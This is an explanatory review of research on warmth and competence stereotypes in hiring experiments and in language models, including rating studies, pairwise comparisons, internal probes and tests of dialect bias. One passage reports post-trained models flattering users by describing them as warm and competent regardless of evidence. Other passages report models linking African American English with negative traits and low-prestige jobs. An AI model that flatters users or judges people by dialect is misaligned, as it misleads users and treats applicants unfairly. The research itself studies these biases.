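A more direct test is to change how warm or competent an individual applicant appears. *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination* (Veit, Arnu and colleagues, 2021) analysed employers' responses to 13,162 fictitious applications in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each employer received one application for one of six jobs, from cook to software developer. A random half of the cover letters described the applicant as "a pleasant and warm person" and a team player. Independently, a random half described the applicant as a fast learner who trained new colleagues, and the résumés sent with those letters listed extra responsibilities.

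The competence signal raised the rate of positive responses by about one percentage point, but the effect was only marginally significant and disappeared when the researchers adjusted for unequal group sizes. The warmth signal had no effect. Veit and colleagues had expected warmth to help more in jobs with customer contact and competence to help more in highly skilled jobs. The differences were in the expected direction, but none was significant.

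Group membership made far more difference. The positive response rate for applicants of European immigrant origin was 4 percentage points lower than for native-majority applicants. The gap was 7 points for applicants of Asian origin and 9 points for those of Middle Eastern or African origin. Women did 5 points better than men, although a related study by some of the same researchers found this advantage only for majority-group women in mostly female jobs.

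These results do not necessarily contradict those of Gallo and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Gallo and colleagues measured what people already believe about someone with a given name, while Veit and colleagues added a claim by the applicant. Employers may give little weight to such claims, since anyone can write that they are friendly, and those who reject an application after seeing the name never read the claim. A null result for the added sentence therefore does not show that the stereotype has no effect.

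Veit and colleagues suggest that names and origins may themselves have signaled warmth and competence. The order of the four origin groups fits this idea, since earlier research found that people in Western countries see Europeans as warm and competent, East Asians as competent but cold, and people from the global South as neither warm nor competent. But the researchers did not measure these stereotypes among the employers, and the order would be the same if employers simply preferred people who seemed culturally closer to them.

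Each design also has a weakness that the other avoids. Names differ in many ways besides warmth and competence, so we cannot tell from the correlation in Gallo and colleagues' study which of these differences employers respond to. Random assignment lets Veit and colleagues isolate the effect of their sentences, but the sentences may have been too weak. In a follow-up survey, the sentences changed readers' impressions only slightly, even though those readers had more time than a busy recruiter.

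Veit and colleagues describe a Swedish experiment by Jens Agerström and colleagues that used stronger signals, including negative ones. Men with Arab names who came across as warm and competent got about as many interview invitations as men with Swedish names who came across as cold and incompetent. In every other comparison, the men with Swedish names did better. Information about the individual can apparently make up for a group's disadvantage, but in this experiment it took a very large difference between the applicants.

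### Which groups employers turn away

Meta-analyses give a broader picture by pooling many experiments. Lippens and colleagues combined 306 correspondence experiments covering more than 900,000 applications. A later overview by researchers at Ghent University, *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, reports updated averages that are somewhat closer to equal treatment. The table shows discrimination ratios, with the overview's percentages converted to the same scale.

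| Group | Stereotype in the surveys | Lippens and colleagues | *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | Warmer than competent | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Older people | Warmer than competent | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Racial and ethnic minorities | Varies by group | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Women | Fairly high on both | 1.07, without outliers | Slightly above 1 |

The low ratios for older and disabled people fit the earlier calculation from survey scores, in which being seen as warmer rarely made up for being seen as incompetent. But some employers may instead have judged that a disability would limit the person in that particular job, which the experimenters could not always rule out. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.90. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe reviewed 69 experiments on disability and hiring and found that the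 size of the effect varied.

Age discrimination differs more between the United States and Europe than the stereotype of older people seems to. Lippens and colleagues found a callback ratio of 0.69 in the United States and 0.52 in Europe, even though the "older" applicants in the European experiments were generally younger than those in the American ones. Yet surveys in Belgium and several other countries found much the same stereotype as in the United States. The Ghent overview suggests that fixed retirement ages and stronger job protection make European employers more cautious. The experiments and surveys are only loosely comparable, because the applicants were often about 50, while the surveys asked about elderly people.

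Americans rate Asians well above Black people for competence, so comparing the two groups helps test whether a reputation for competence protects applicants. Worldwide, the ratio was lower for applicants of East or South-East Asian origin (0.57) than for Black applicants (0.64). In the Americas alone, with outliers removed, it was higher for the Asian applicants (0.78) than for Black applicants (0.68). But the 0.78 estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no discrimination, so it remains unclear whether such a reputation helps.

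Landlords are another useful comparison because they have no reason to care how well a tenant would do a job. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, combined experiments on hiring and renting and found that racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring. They suggest that employers' dislike of working closely with some groups may play a part. In the stereotype content model, that would be closer to seeing a group as cold than as incompetent. For disability, they found no significant difference between the two markets, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

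The average gender gap combines opposite preferences in different jobs. In Park and Oh's American data, women's callback rate in nursing was about 2.1 times men's. The estimates for lawyers and engineers favoured men, but they were based on little data and were not statistically significant. The share of women in a job predicted the gender gap, while the job's skill requirements, pay and prestige did not. This pattern was clear for White applicants but not for Black ones. Job fit predicts the difference between nursing and law if nursing needs warmth and law needs competence, but employers may simply prefer the kind of person who already does the job.

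### A model could match beliefs but not employers

If a language model rated names exactly as Gallo and colleagues' participants did, its ratings would have a correlation of 0.33 with callback rates and so would account for only about 11% (0.33²) of the variation between names. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because a single name's callback rate may depend on a small number of applications. Even so, a model that chose applicants by these ratings could easily choose differently from employers.

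The difference could be largest for groups with mixed stereotypes. A model might favour Asian applicants if it had learned that they are competent and that hiring should reward competence, whereas employers in many countries call them back less often. Conversely, a model could prefer women for nursing, as American employers do, because it had learned that most nurses are women, even if it rated women no warmer than men.

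## Asking models to rate and describe social groups

The most direct way to find out whether a language model reproduces human stereotypes is to ask it the questions that psychologists ask people. A researcher names a group, asks the model to rate how warm or competent its members are on a scale from 1 to 5, repeats this for many groups, and compares the scores with a human survey. This takes little effort, and the scores are on the same scales that Fiske and colleagues used. But they only measure how a model answers questions about stereotypes, and the model may behave differently when it describes or chooses a person.

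### Reporting a stereotype and endorsing it

Jeoung, Ge and Diesner (2023), in *STEREOMAP*, put the questions from the 2002 survey to three models. They kept its wording, which asks how society views each group rather than what the respondent believes. A lecturer who tells students that Americans see older people as kind but incapable may think the stereotype is false. A model that rates older people 2 out of 5 for competence is likewise describing public opinion, and 2 may be the correct answer. If its scores agree with people's, the model can describe their stereotypes accurately, but it might still treat an older applicant fairly.

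Other researchers ask for the model's own view. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models for their "default impression" of people from each region of China. A low score here is closer to an endorsement, because the prompt doesn't attribute the opinion to anyone else.

It is unclear how much scores change when a prompt asks for the model's own view of a group instead of society's. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, asked ChatGPT for words that "most Americans" would think describe a group, then checked their results by asking for words that "you believe" describe it. Their conclusions held under both wordings, but those conclusions were mainly about how two measures of ChatGPT's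 answers relate to each other. A model trained to be inoffensive could still give kinder answers about its own view than about society's. To find out, researchers would have to compare answers to both versions with the same human survey.

Another problem is that models refuse to answer some questions. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, refused almost every question that Jeoung and colleagues asked about poor Black people, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 refused at most about 5% of questions about any group. ChatGPT returned only warnings when Nicolas and Caliskan asked about Black people, so they dropped that category. The missing groups are the ones that developers worry about most, so a correlation across the remaining groups may overstate or understate how closely a model matches people.

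### The first comparisons with human ratings

Before ChatGPT's release, *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) adapted Koch and colleagues' rival theory, which sorts groups by agency, beliefs and communion. The study compared the associations in English-language models with judgments about groups' traits collected from people in the United States.

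Jeoung and colleagues used warmth and competence instead, and asked every question ten times. They then sorted the groups into five clusters, as Fiske and colleagues had done, and compared the results with the 2002 survey. The table shows competence, then warmth, for five of the groups. Each figure is the average for the group's whole cluster.

| Group | 2002 survey | GPT-3.5 | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|
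| Rich people | 4.29, 3.23 | 3.86, 3.08 | 3.97, 2.36 |
| Older people | 2.28, 3.73 | 3.03, 3.73 | 3.49, 4.18 |
| Women | 3.78, 3.79 | 3.03, 3.73 | 3.94, 3.74 |
| Black people | 3.16, 3.14 | 2.22, 2.68 | 3.49, 4.18 |
| Homeless people | 1.97, 2.42 | 2.22, 2.68 | 2.08, 2.68 |

GPT-3.5 and Bard both reproduced the two best-known mixed stereotypes, rating rich people as more competent than warm and older people as warmer than competent. Their ratings of Black people differed sharply. GPT-3.5's ratings placed Black people in the same cluster as homeless people, well below their position in the human survey, while Bard's placed them with older and disabled people in a cluster rated very warm.

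Jeoung and colleagues did not report a correlation between the models' ratings and people's, but giving each group its cluster's average score yields a rough estimate. For competence, the correlation with the 2002 survey is about 0.76 for text-davinci-003, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.74 for Bard. For warmth, it is about 0.64, 0.38 and 0.43. The true correlations could be higher or lower, because these estimates ignore differences within clusters. American attitudes to groups such as gay men and Muslims also changed in the 21 years between the survey and the models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

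The models' answers about behaviour were broadly in line with the BIAS map. The models said that Americans tend to help groups the models rated as warm (correlations of 0.63 to 0.66) and to cooperate with groups the models rated as competent (0.60 to 0.81). Jeoung and colleagues describe the cooperation result as the opposite of the human finding, which they report as a correlation of −0.77. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because the BIAS map predicts that people cooperate with groups they consider competent.

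### Letting models choose the words

A rating scale measures only the traits that the researcher chose to include. Nicolas and Caliskan therefore asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to list 50 single words for each of 1,366 terms covering 87 social categories. They used a dictionary built for stereotype research to identify which words concern warmth or competence, and whether each word is at the high end ("friendly") or the low end ("unfriendly").

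Each dimension has two scores. Direction is the balance of high and low words, from −1 to 1. Representativeness is the share of all words that concern the dimension, whether high or low. The distinction matters because Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent, but when describing them freely, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. A model could match people's ratings of both jobs perfectly without reproducing this difference in their descriptions.

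ChatGPT's direction scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's for warmth and 0.50 for competence. For representativeness, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50. SBERT, an older model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, mostly had much lower correlations, with 0.12 and 0.18 for direction. Even a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers. However, free descriptions are noisier than ratings, because two people with the same opinion of a group may choose different words.

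When the researchers used the same method but gave ChatGPT surnames instead of group labels, it mentioned competence less often for Hispanic surnames (31% of its words) than for White ones (43%). Its words about competence were slightly more positive for Hispanic surnames (0.93) than for White ones (0.88), so ratings would probably have missed the difference in frequency.

### Fourteen kinds of stereotype

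In a second paper, *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) sorted the words by topic into 14 dimensions, including morality, ability, status, beliefs, health and appearance. They also added two models with downloadable weights, Mixtral 8x7B and the base version of Llama 3 8B. The 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94% of each model's words, but the two classic dimensions, warmth and competence, covered only 54% to 63%. Even a perfect match on those two would therefore leave much of what the models wrote unexamined.

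The models mentioned each dimension about as often as people had in an earlier survey, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. These correlations compare averages over all the groups. They show that models and people both mention ability often and geography rarely, but a model could achieve the same correlation while attaching the wrong traits to every group.

The correlations for direction were lower, at 0.56 to 0.60, mainly because of deviance, the researchers' term for a dimension that runs from ordinary (−1) to unusual (1). People's words averaged −0.52, while the models' averaged between 0.37 and 0.59. Without deviance, the published averages give correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. The reversal may come from the number of words requested, because the models had to produce 50 and human surveys usually ask for ten or fewer. A person giving a few words may write "normal", but a model giving 50 will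 need more distinctive ones.

The two models trained as assistants also described groups more favorably than people did. On a scale from −1 to 1, their words averaged 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral, compared with −0.03 for the base version of Llama 3. Average direction scores for morality and sociability were slightly negative for people and Llama but clearly positive for the two assistants. This is consistent with post-training adding politeness to stereotypes learned from text. But the three models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

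ChatGPT described groups in more flattering words than Llama 3 did, which put it further from people's general level of negativity, but it came closer to their view of which groups society looks down on. How positive ChatGPT's words were for a group accounted for 55% of the variation in people's overall evaluations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.74. The correlation was just over 0.5 for both Mixtral and Llama 3.

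### Sexual and gender minorities

The 2002 survey included gay men but not lesbians, bisexual people or transgender people. The newer studies cover all of these groups, and their results suggest that models distinguish them mainly by something other than warmth and competence. In an extended version of their survey, Jeoung and colleagues also asked how far Americans see each group as "traditional". Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 both gave transgender people the lowest possible score in all ten runs. A chart of warmth and competence would not show this result, which fits Koch and colleagues' emphasis on beliefs.

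Nicolas and Caliskan found that ChatGPT's words for gay people often concerned their membership of social groups, while its words for heterosexual people, such as "average" and "normal", emphasised how ordinary they are. This contrast implies that heterosexuality is the standard and being gay is a departure from it, even though the words are not insults.

There is little evidence on whether people hold the same stereotypes. The overall correlations pool many categories, so they cannot show how closely ChatGPT's stereotypes of a particular group match people's. In Jeoung and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's cluster for gay men scored 3.02 for competence and 2.88 for warmth, slightly below the 2002 figures of 3.16 and 3.14. Bard's cluster was much more favourable, at 3.49 and 4.18.

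### Asking models to compare groups in pairs

When models rate groups one at a time, they tend to reuse a few scores. Wu, Li and Xue tried Jeoung and colleagues' method on 98 groups in *SCoUT* and found that more than a third received exactly the same warmth score. They instead ask a model which of two groups is warmer, or which is more competent. They repeat each question with the groups in both orders and record how often the model picks each one.

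To turn these choices into scores, they use a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It assumes that each group has a fixed score *u* on the dimension, but that the judge perceives it with some random error, whose size is σ. The probability that the judge picks group A over group B is then:

P(A over B) = Φ((*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

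Φ converts a distance into a probability using the bell curve. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A moves further ahead.

Suppose a model picks nurses over lawyers as the warmer group in 9 of 10 trials, and lawyers over bankers in 6 of 10. If σ is 1 for every group, the bottom of the fraction is √2, or about 1.41. Φ reaches 0.9 at 1.28, so nurses are 1.28 × 1.41 = 1.81 points above lawyers. It reaches 0.6 at 0.25, so lawyers are 0.36 points above bankers. That puts nurses 2.17 points above bankers, and the formula predicts that the model will pick nurses over bankers about 94% of the time, even if nobody has asked it to compare the two.

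Wu and colleagues tested the method by fitting the scores to some pairs and predicting the model's preference in others. When they prompted the models to reason before answering, the predictions were right for 84% to 98% of pairs, depending on the model and dimension. Without that prompt, the predictions for the weakest model, DeepSeek-7B, were right for only 69% of pairs on warmth. High accuracy shows that a model's choices are consistent enough to form a ranking, but that ranking could still be quite different from people's.

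The five models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, ranked the groups very similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.923 for warmth and 0.969 for competence. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models share an underlying structure of stereotypes. However, they did not compare the groups' scores with human ratings, so their results don't show whether the models agree with people. Models trained on much of the same text can share the same errors, as Chen and colleagues' ten models did when they overstated women's share of jobs.

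The paper compares the rankings with Fiske and colleagues' theory. When the researchers sorted the groups into four clusters using the scores from Llama 3.3 70B, doctors and teachers fell in the warm and competent cluster, CEOs and lawyers in the competent but cold one, housekeepers and southerners in the warm but less competent one, and criminals and goths in the one low on both. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure will divide almost any evenly spread set of points into four regions. The model's answers about emotions are more informative, because it gave its highest ratings for admiration, envy, pity and contempt to the clusters where the theory predicts each emotion.

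The method also discards information about how large the differences between groups are, because Wu and colleagues rescale the scores so that every model has the same average and spread on each dimension. A model that greatly exaggerated these differences would therefore look the same as one that understated them. Pairwise scores can still show whether a model agrees with people on the order of groups and on which groups are mixed.

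### Looking for the scores inside the model

Wu and colleagues then checked whether the scores correspond to anything inside the model. A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer contains dozens of attention heads, small components that combine information from different words. The researchers recorded each head's output when the model read about a group, then fitted a simple equation, called a probe, to predict the group's score from that output.

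The best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the warmth scores and 0.90 with the competence scores. A model of this size has thousands of heads, so the best one's correlations would be high partly by chance. But the probes also worked on material they had not been fitted to. The 20 best heads gave higher average scores to words that people had rated high in warmth or competence. This is the paper's only comparison with human judgments, and it concerns word meanings rather than opinions about groups.

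In these tests, the gap between high- and low-scoring groups was larger for competence (0.125) than for warmth (0.087), but the gap between high- and low-rated words was larger for warmth (0.081) than for competence (0.038). Wu and colleagues suggest that writers often mention a group's status and abilities together, so a model can learn to link competence to the group itself, whereas warmth depends more on the situation. This explanation would fit the human comparisons, where models came closer to people on competence than on warmth. However, the researchers did not examine any training text.

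Finally, they altered the outputs of the selected heads while the model wrote reviews of professors. A classifier scored how much the reviews emphasised caring, cooperative qualities. The average score was 57.5 with no change, 86.7 when they pushed the heads towards warmth and 40.4 when they pushed them away from it. However, reviews of Hispanic men emphasised these qualities more whichever way the researchers pushed. The experiment shows that changing these heads affects how warmly the model describes people, but it doesn't show that the model relies on these heads when it compares groups.

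### Ratings and choices for 34 Chinese regions

Di and colleagues' July 2026 study tests both ratings and choices in six newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2. Each model rated the residents of all 34 provincial-level regions of China on four traits related to warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four related to competence, such as ambition.

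In every model, regions with higher competence ratings tended to get lower warmth ratings. The rank correlations ranged from −0.56 for Gemini to −0.16 for GPT-5.4, and all but GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. Mixed stereotypes were clearer here than in the North American ratings of names, where warmth and competence rose together. The ratings also fit the theory's claim that status produces a reputation for competence. Across the 31 mainland regions, economic output had an average correlation of 0.81 with competence ratings and −0.33 with warmth ratings.

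The models' rankings were again similar, with average rank correlations of 0.88 for competence and 0.76 for warmth, and they changed little when the researchers switched from Chinese to English prompts. But Di and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, did not survey people. They call the trade-off "human-like" because it resembles the general theory, so the study does not show whether Chinese people hold these views of these regions.

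Each model also made forced choices between two people who differed only in their home region. Some questions asked who was more likely to work in a given job, such as courier or physician, and others asked whom the model would choose as a partner or trust with an important matter. Di and colleagues did not test whether the choices followed the ratings but published both for every region. The table gives correlations calculated from those scores for two of the models.

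| Compared across 34 regions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence rating and choice for high-prestige jobs | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Competence rating and choice of whom to trust | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Trustworthiness rating and choice of whom to trust | −0.12 | 0.33 |

The choices for high-prestige jobs closely followed the competence ratings, but the choices about trust did not follow the trustworthiness ratings, at least in GPT-5.4. It rated people from Beijing 3.0 for trustworthiness, the joint lowest score of any region, yet chose them as the more trustworthy person in 97% of comparisons. It rated Tibetans 4.1, one of the highest scores, but chose them in only 15%.

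Part of the explanation may be the question, which asked who should handle "an important matter", a task that needs ability as well as honesty. Wealth is another possible explanation. Regions with higher incomes tended to do better in the social choices, with an average correlation of 0.72, so a general preference for prosperous places could produce both the high competence ratings and the choices. The job questions also asked who was *more likely* to hold a job, rather than whom to hire, and people from richer regions may in fact hold more professional jobs. Even so, GPT-5.4's ratings alone would have been a poor guide to its choices about trust.

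### Could models be reciting the surveys?

Textbooks and later papers have reproduced the 2002 results many times, and much of that material is probably in the models' training text. A model could therefore answer a survey question by repeating a published finding. It would then be learning from human writing that describes stereotypes rather than human writing that expresses them.

Jeoung and colleagues' study is the most vulnerable to this problem because it reuses the original groups and wording. Bard's "competent but cold" cluster contained the same six groups as the survey's. When the researchers asked Bard to explain its ratings of groups' economic success, it cited census figures and the Pew Research Center. Those sources cover incomes, not stereotypes, and a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a rating. But the citations show that Bard could draw on published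 research when answering such questions.

Simply repeating the survey would not have produced these errors. The survey grouped women with middle-class people and placed Black people in the middle of the range, but GPT-3.5 did neither. Text-davinci-003 rated housewives 5.0 out of 5 for wealth and 4.9 for status, though the 2002 survey found that they were stereotyped as warm but not very competent. The *Real Housewives* television series is a more likely source for these ratings. The correlations for free descriptions were also modest, which makes it unlikely that the models had memorised people's answers.

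The 2002 survey is an even less likely source for the regional results because it did not cover Chinese provinces. The models' training data may have included Chinese research on regional stereotypes, but the strong link with economic output suggests a simpler source, such as the many texts that describe some regions as rich and modern and others as poor and rural.

None of these studies directly tested whether models were reciting published findings. Researchers could do so by asking people and models about groups that no published survey had covered when the developers collected the training text. If a model matched people as well on those groups as on the familiar ones, memorised findings could not explain the match. If it did much worse, its earlier scores would mostly reflect memorised research, and researchers could infer little from them about how it treats an older applicant.

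## Indirect tests: dialect, word association and internal representations

Researchers began testing models indirectly because direct questions no longer revealed much bias. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 several standard bias tests. One of them, BBQ, includes questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, "didn't work hard enough to keep their job". When the text gave no basis for an answer, GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that it lacked the information. In the other tests, it wrote about different groups in a similar tone, and its yes-or-no decisions hardly changed with a person's demographics.

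GPT-4 might have passed because it no longer linked these groups with the stereotypes, or because post-training had taught it not to express them when a question was obviously about bias. Surveys of people have the same problem, since respondents who express no stereotypes may still hold them.

Models may also flatter the person asking. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small models write messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". They then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer. When asked about "me", the user, the models matched the original traits only 48% to 57% of the time, close to chance, because they strongly favoured "warm" and "competent". When asked about an unnamed author, they were correct 60% to 81% of the time. Base models were also unreliable but did not always favour positive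 traits, so post-training may be adding the flattery.

Indirect tests measure a model's stereotypes without asking for its opinion of a group. Some replace the group's name with a cue such as dialect, some have the model sort words, and others measure its internal activity instead of its answers.

### The Princeton adjective studies

To judge whether a hidden stereotype resembles a human one, researchers need a record of what people have believed. The longest such record began with the 1933 Princeton study, in which Katz and Braly asked students to pick from a list the five adjectives that best described each of several ethnic groups. Other researchers published replications in 1951, 1969 and 2012.

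Participants' descriptions of African Americans became more favourable over time. In 1933 the five leading adjectives were "lazy", "ignorant", "musical", "religious" and "stupid". In 2012 they were "loud", "loyal", "musical", "religious" and "aggressive". Psychologists disagree about whether people's beliefs changed or only what they were willing to tick on a form.

### Judging writers by their dialect

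Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, looked for these stereotypes in models without mentioning race. They adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Instead of recordings, they used tweets in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard counterpart begins "I am so happy".

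The researchers put each text into an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says [text] tends to be". They recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective on the Princeton list as the next word, then compared the two dialects:

association = average of log(*P*<sub>AAE</sub> / *P*<sub>SAE</sub>)

*P*<sub>AAE</sub> is the adjective's probability after a text in African American English, and *P*<sub>SAE</sub> is its probability after the standard version. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the first and 0.2% after the second, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. A positive average means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

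Hofmann and colleagues ran the test on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning and on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. The pairs isolate grammar and vocabulary. The unrelated tweets are more realistic, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar, so the researchers combined them.

To compare a model with people, Hofmann and colleagues ranked all the adjectives by their association in the model and checked how high people's top five adjectives ranked. Their measure builds on average precision, which is calculated by going down the model's ranking and, at each adjective that people also chose, finding the share of adjectives so far that were people's choices. The average of these shares is the average precision. They calculated it for people's top adjective alone, then for their top two, and so on up to five, and averaged the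 results so that the order of people's choices also counted.

Suppose people's top two adjectives are "lazy" and "ignorant", in that order, and the model ranks them first and fourth. The precision for "lazy" alone is 1. For both adjectives, it is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75, because the model's first adjective and two of its first four are among people's choices. The score is the mean of 1 and 0.75, which is 0.875. If people had put "ignorant" first, the precision for their top choice would be 1/4 and the score would fall to 0.5. With five adjectives, a model scores 1 if its top five match people's in the same order, while a random ranking scores about 0.162.

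### Modern answers, older associations

The researchers also asked the models openly about Black and White people, using the same adjectives. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the agreement with each human study for GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3.5. It leaves out GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not give all the probabilities. The table averages the preprint's figures.

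| What the adjectives came from | 1933 | 1951 | 1969 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, four models | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Open questions about race, four models | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Open questions, without RoBERTa | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In all four models, the adjectives triggered by dialect agreed most with the 1933 stereotype and less with each later one. On average, the models' stated views agreed more with later stereotypes, but much of this trend comes from RoBERTa, a model from 2019. RoBERTa was also the only model whose stated views agreed with people significantly better than chance, and only for 1969 and 2012. In most models, the stated views weren't very close to either old or recent human stereotypes. For example, GPT-4's leading adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant", none of which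 was among people's top five in any year.

When dialect was the only cue, GPT-4's top adjectives for the writers were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". GPT-3.5's were "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious". People rate such words as even less favourable than those on the 1933 list, which included "musical" and "religious". The models repeated negative traits from the old stereotype but not the positive ones. In the terms of the stereotype content model, they portrayed the writers as low in both warmth and competence, which is closer to the 2002 stereotype of poor Black people than to that of Black people in general.

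Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' dialect stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments. But participants in the Princeton studies described a named racial group, while the models described the writers of particular tweets, and a dialect can also suggest social class and education. People judge speakers of African American English harshly too. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, listeners thought a Black man giving an alibi was less educated, less trustworthy and more criminal when he used the dialect than when he used standard English. To compare the size of the bias, researchers would need people to choose adjectives for the same tweets.

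The result does not seem to reflect a general bias against non-standard writing. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with artificial errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against errors was an adequate explanation. Individual features of African American English, such as leaving out "is" or using "finna" for the near future, were each enough to bring out the stereotypes.

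Larger models had stronger dialect stereotypes but weaker stated ones. Training with human feedback seemed to change only the stated stereotypes. GPT-3 had no such training, and the adjectives it openly gave for Black people scored −0.22 for favourability on a scale from −2 to 2, while GPT-3.5's scored 1.05. (The published article omits the minus sign, but GPT-3's adjectives included "aggressive" and "lazy", which indicates a negative score.) The adjectives triggered by dialect scored −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, which was not a significant difference.

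This is roughly what the inheritance hypothesis predicts if developers correct only the biases they look for. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers filter openly racist text and train models not to repeat it, but common human feedback datasets contain no examples that teach models to treat the two dialects equally.

### Dialect and job prestige

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with occupations in place of adjectives. The average association across 84 occupations was −0.046, so on average the models were slightly less likely to link speakers of African American English with a job. They linked the dialect least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. They linked it most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and with entertainment jobs such as singer and comedian.

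The researchers then compared the associations with Americans' ratings of job prestige on a scale from 1 to 9. An increase of 0.1 in a job's association with African American English went with a fall of 0.78 points in prestige (a slope of −7.8). The associations accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige, a correlation of about −0.44. The pattern was weaker in GPT-3.5, which linked the dialect especially strongly with music and entertainment.

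A stereotype of low competence would explain this slope but not the singers and comedians. Those occupations fit a more specific stereotype of Black Americans as entertainers. The word "musical" also reflects this stereotype, which scales for warmth and competence would miss.

### Dialect in newer models

Hofmann and colleagues tested models from 2019 to 2023, but the bias has persisted. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The table shows the average gap between ratings of texts in African American English and in standard English. A negative gap means the texts in African American English were rated lower.

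| Rating | Average gap | Models with a negative gap | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated | −0.688 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 | 16 | 9 |

The gaps for intelligence and self-discipline, the traits closest to "stupid" and "lazy", are much smaller than those for tone and education. Tone ratings describe the writing, and tweets in either dialect are rarely professional. But African American English has consistent grammatical rules, so using it isn't a sign of carelessness, and the lower hireability ratings are judgments of the person. This study used ratings and Hofmann and colleagues used word probabilities, so comparing their results can't show whether the bias has grown or shrunk.

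Measured bias also depends on how the texts are presented. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets with the same meaning, either separately or together, and found more bias when the tweets were rated together. An employer using a model to compare two applicants would be presenting them together.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, found large differences between models. They asked three small models to describe the writer of each text by picking three adjectives from a list of six, half of them insults. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose insults in 24 of 45 picks for African American English and 5 of 45 for standard English. When it had to assign each writer a job as either a janitor or a software engineer, it made 14 of the 15 writers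 of African American English janitors, compared with 8 of the 15 writers of standard English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no gap in the job test.

That study is too small to rank the models. It used only 15 pairs of sentences, and in some pairs the two sentences barely differ. One "standard" sentence contains "ain't". The test also made the models choose between two jobs, although nothing in sentences such as "I'm just trying to get by" suggests either.

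Some evidence suggests how models could acquire a dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality filters remove it. It also cites research finding that reward models, which score possible answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English. If so, post-training could add to the bias as well as fail to remove it.

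### People and models rating Dutch street language

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on the same task, which most dialect studies don't do. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and includes words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and languages spoken in Morocco. In the study, 83 Dutch speakers and seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, rated Straattaal and standard Dutch from 0 to 100 on six attributes, such as whether speakers seemed young or had a migration background.

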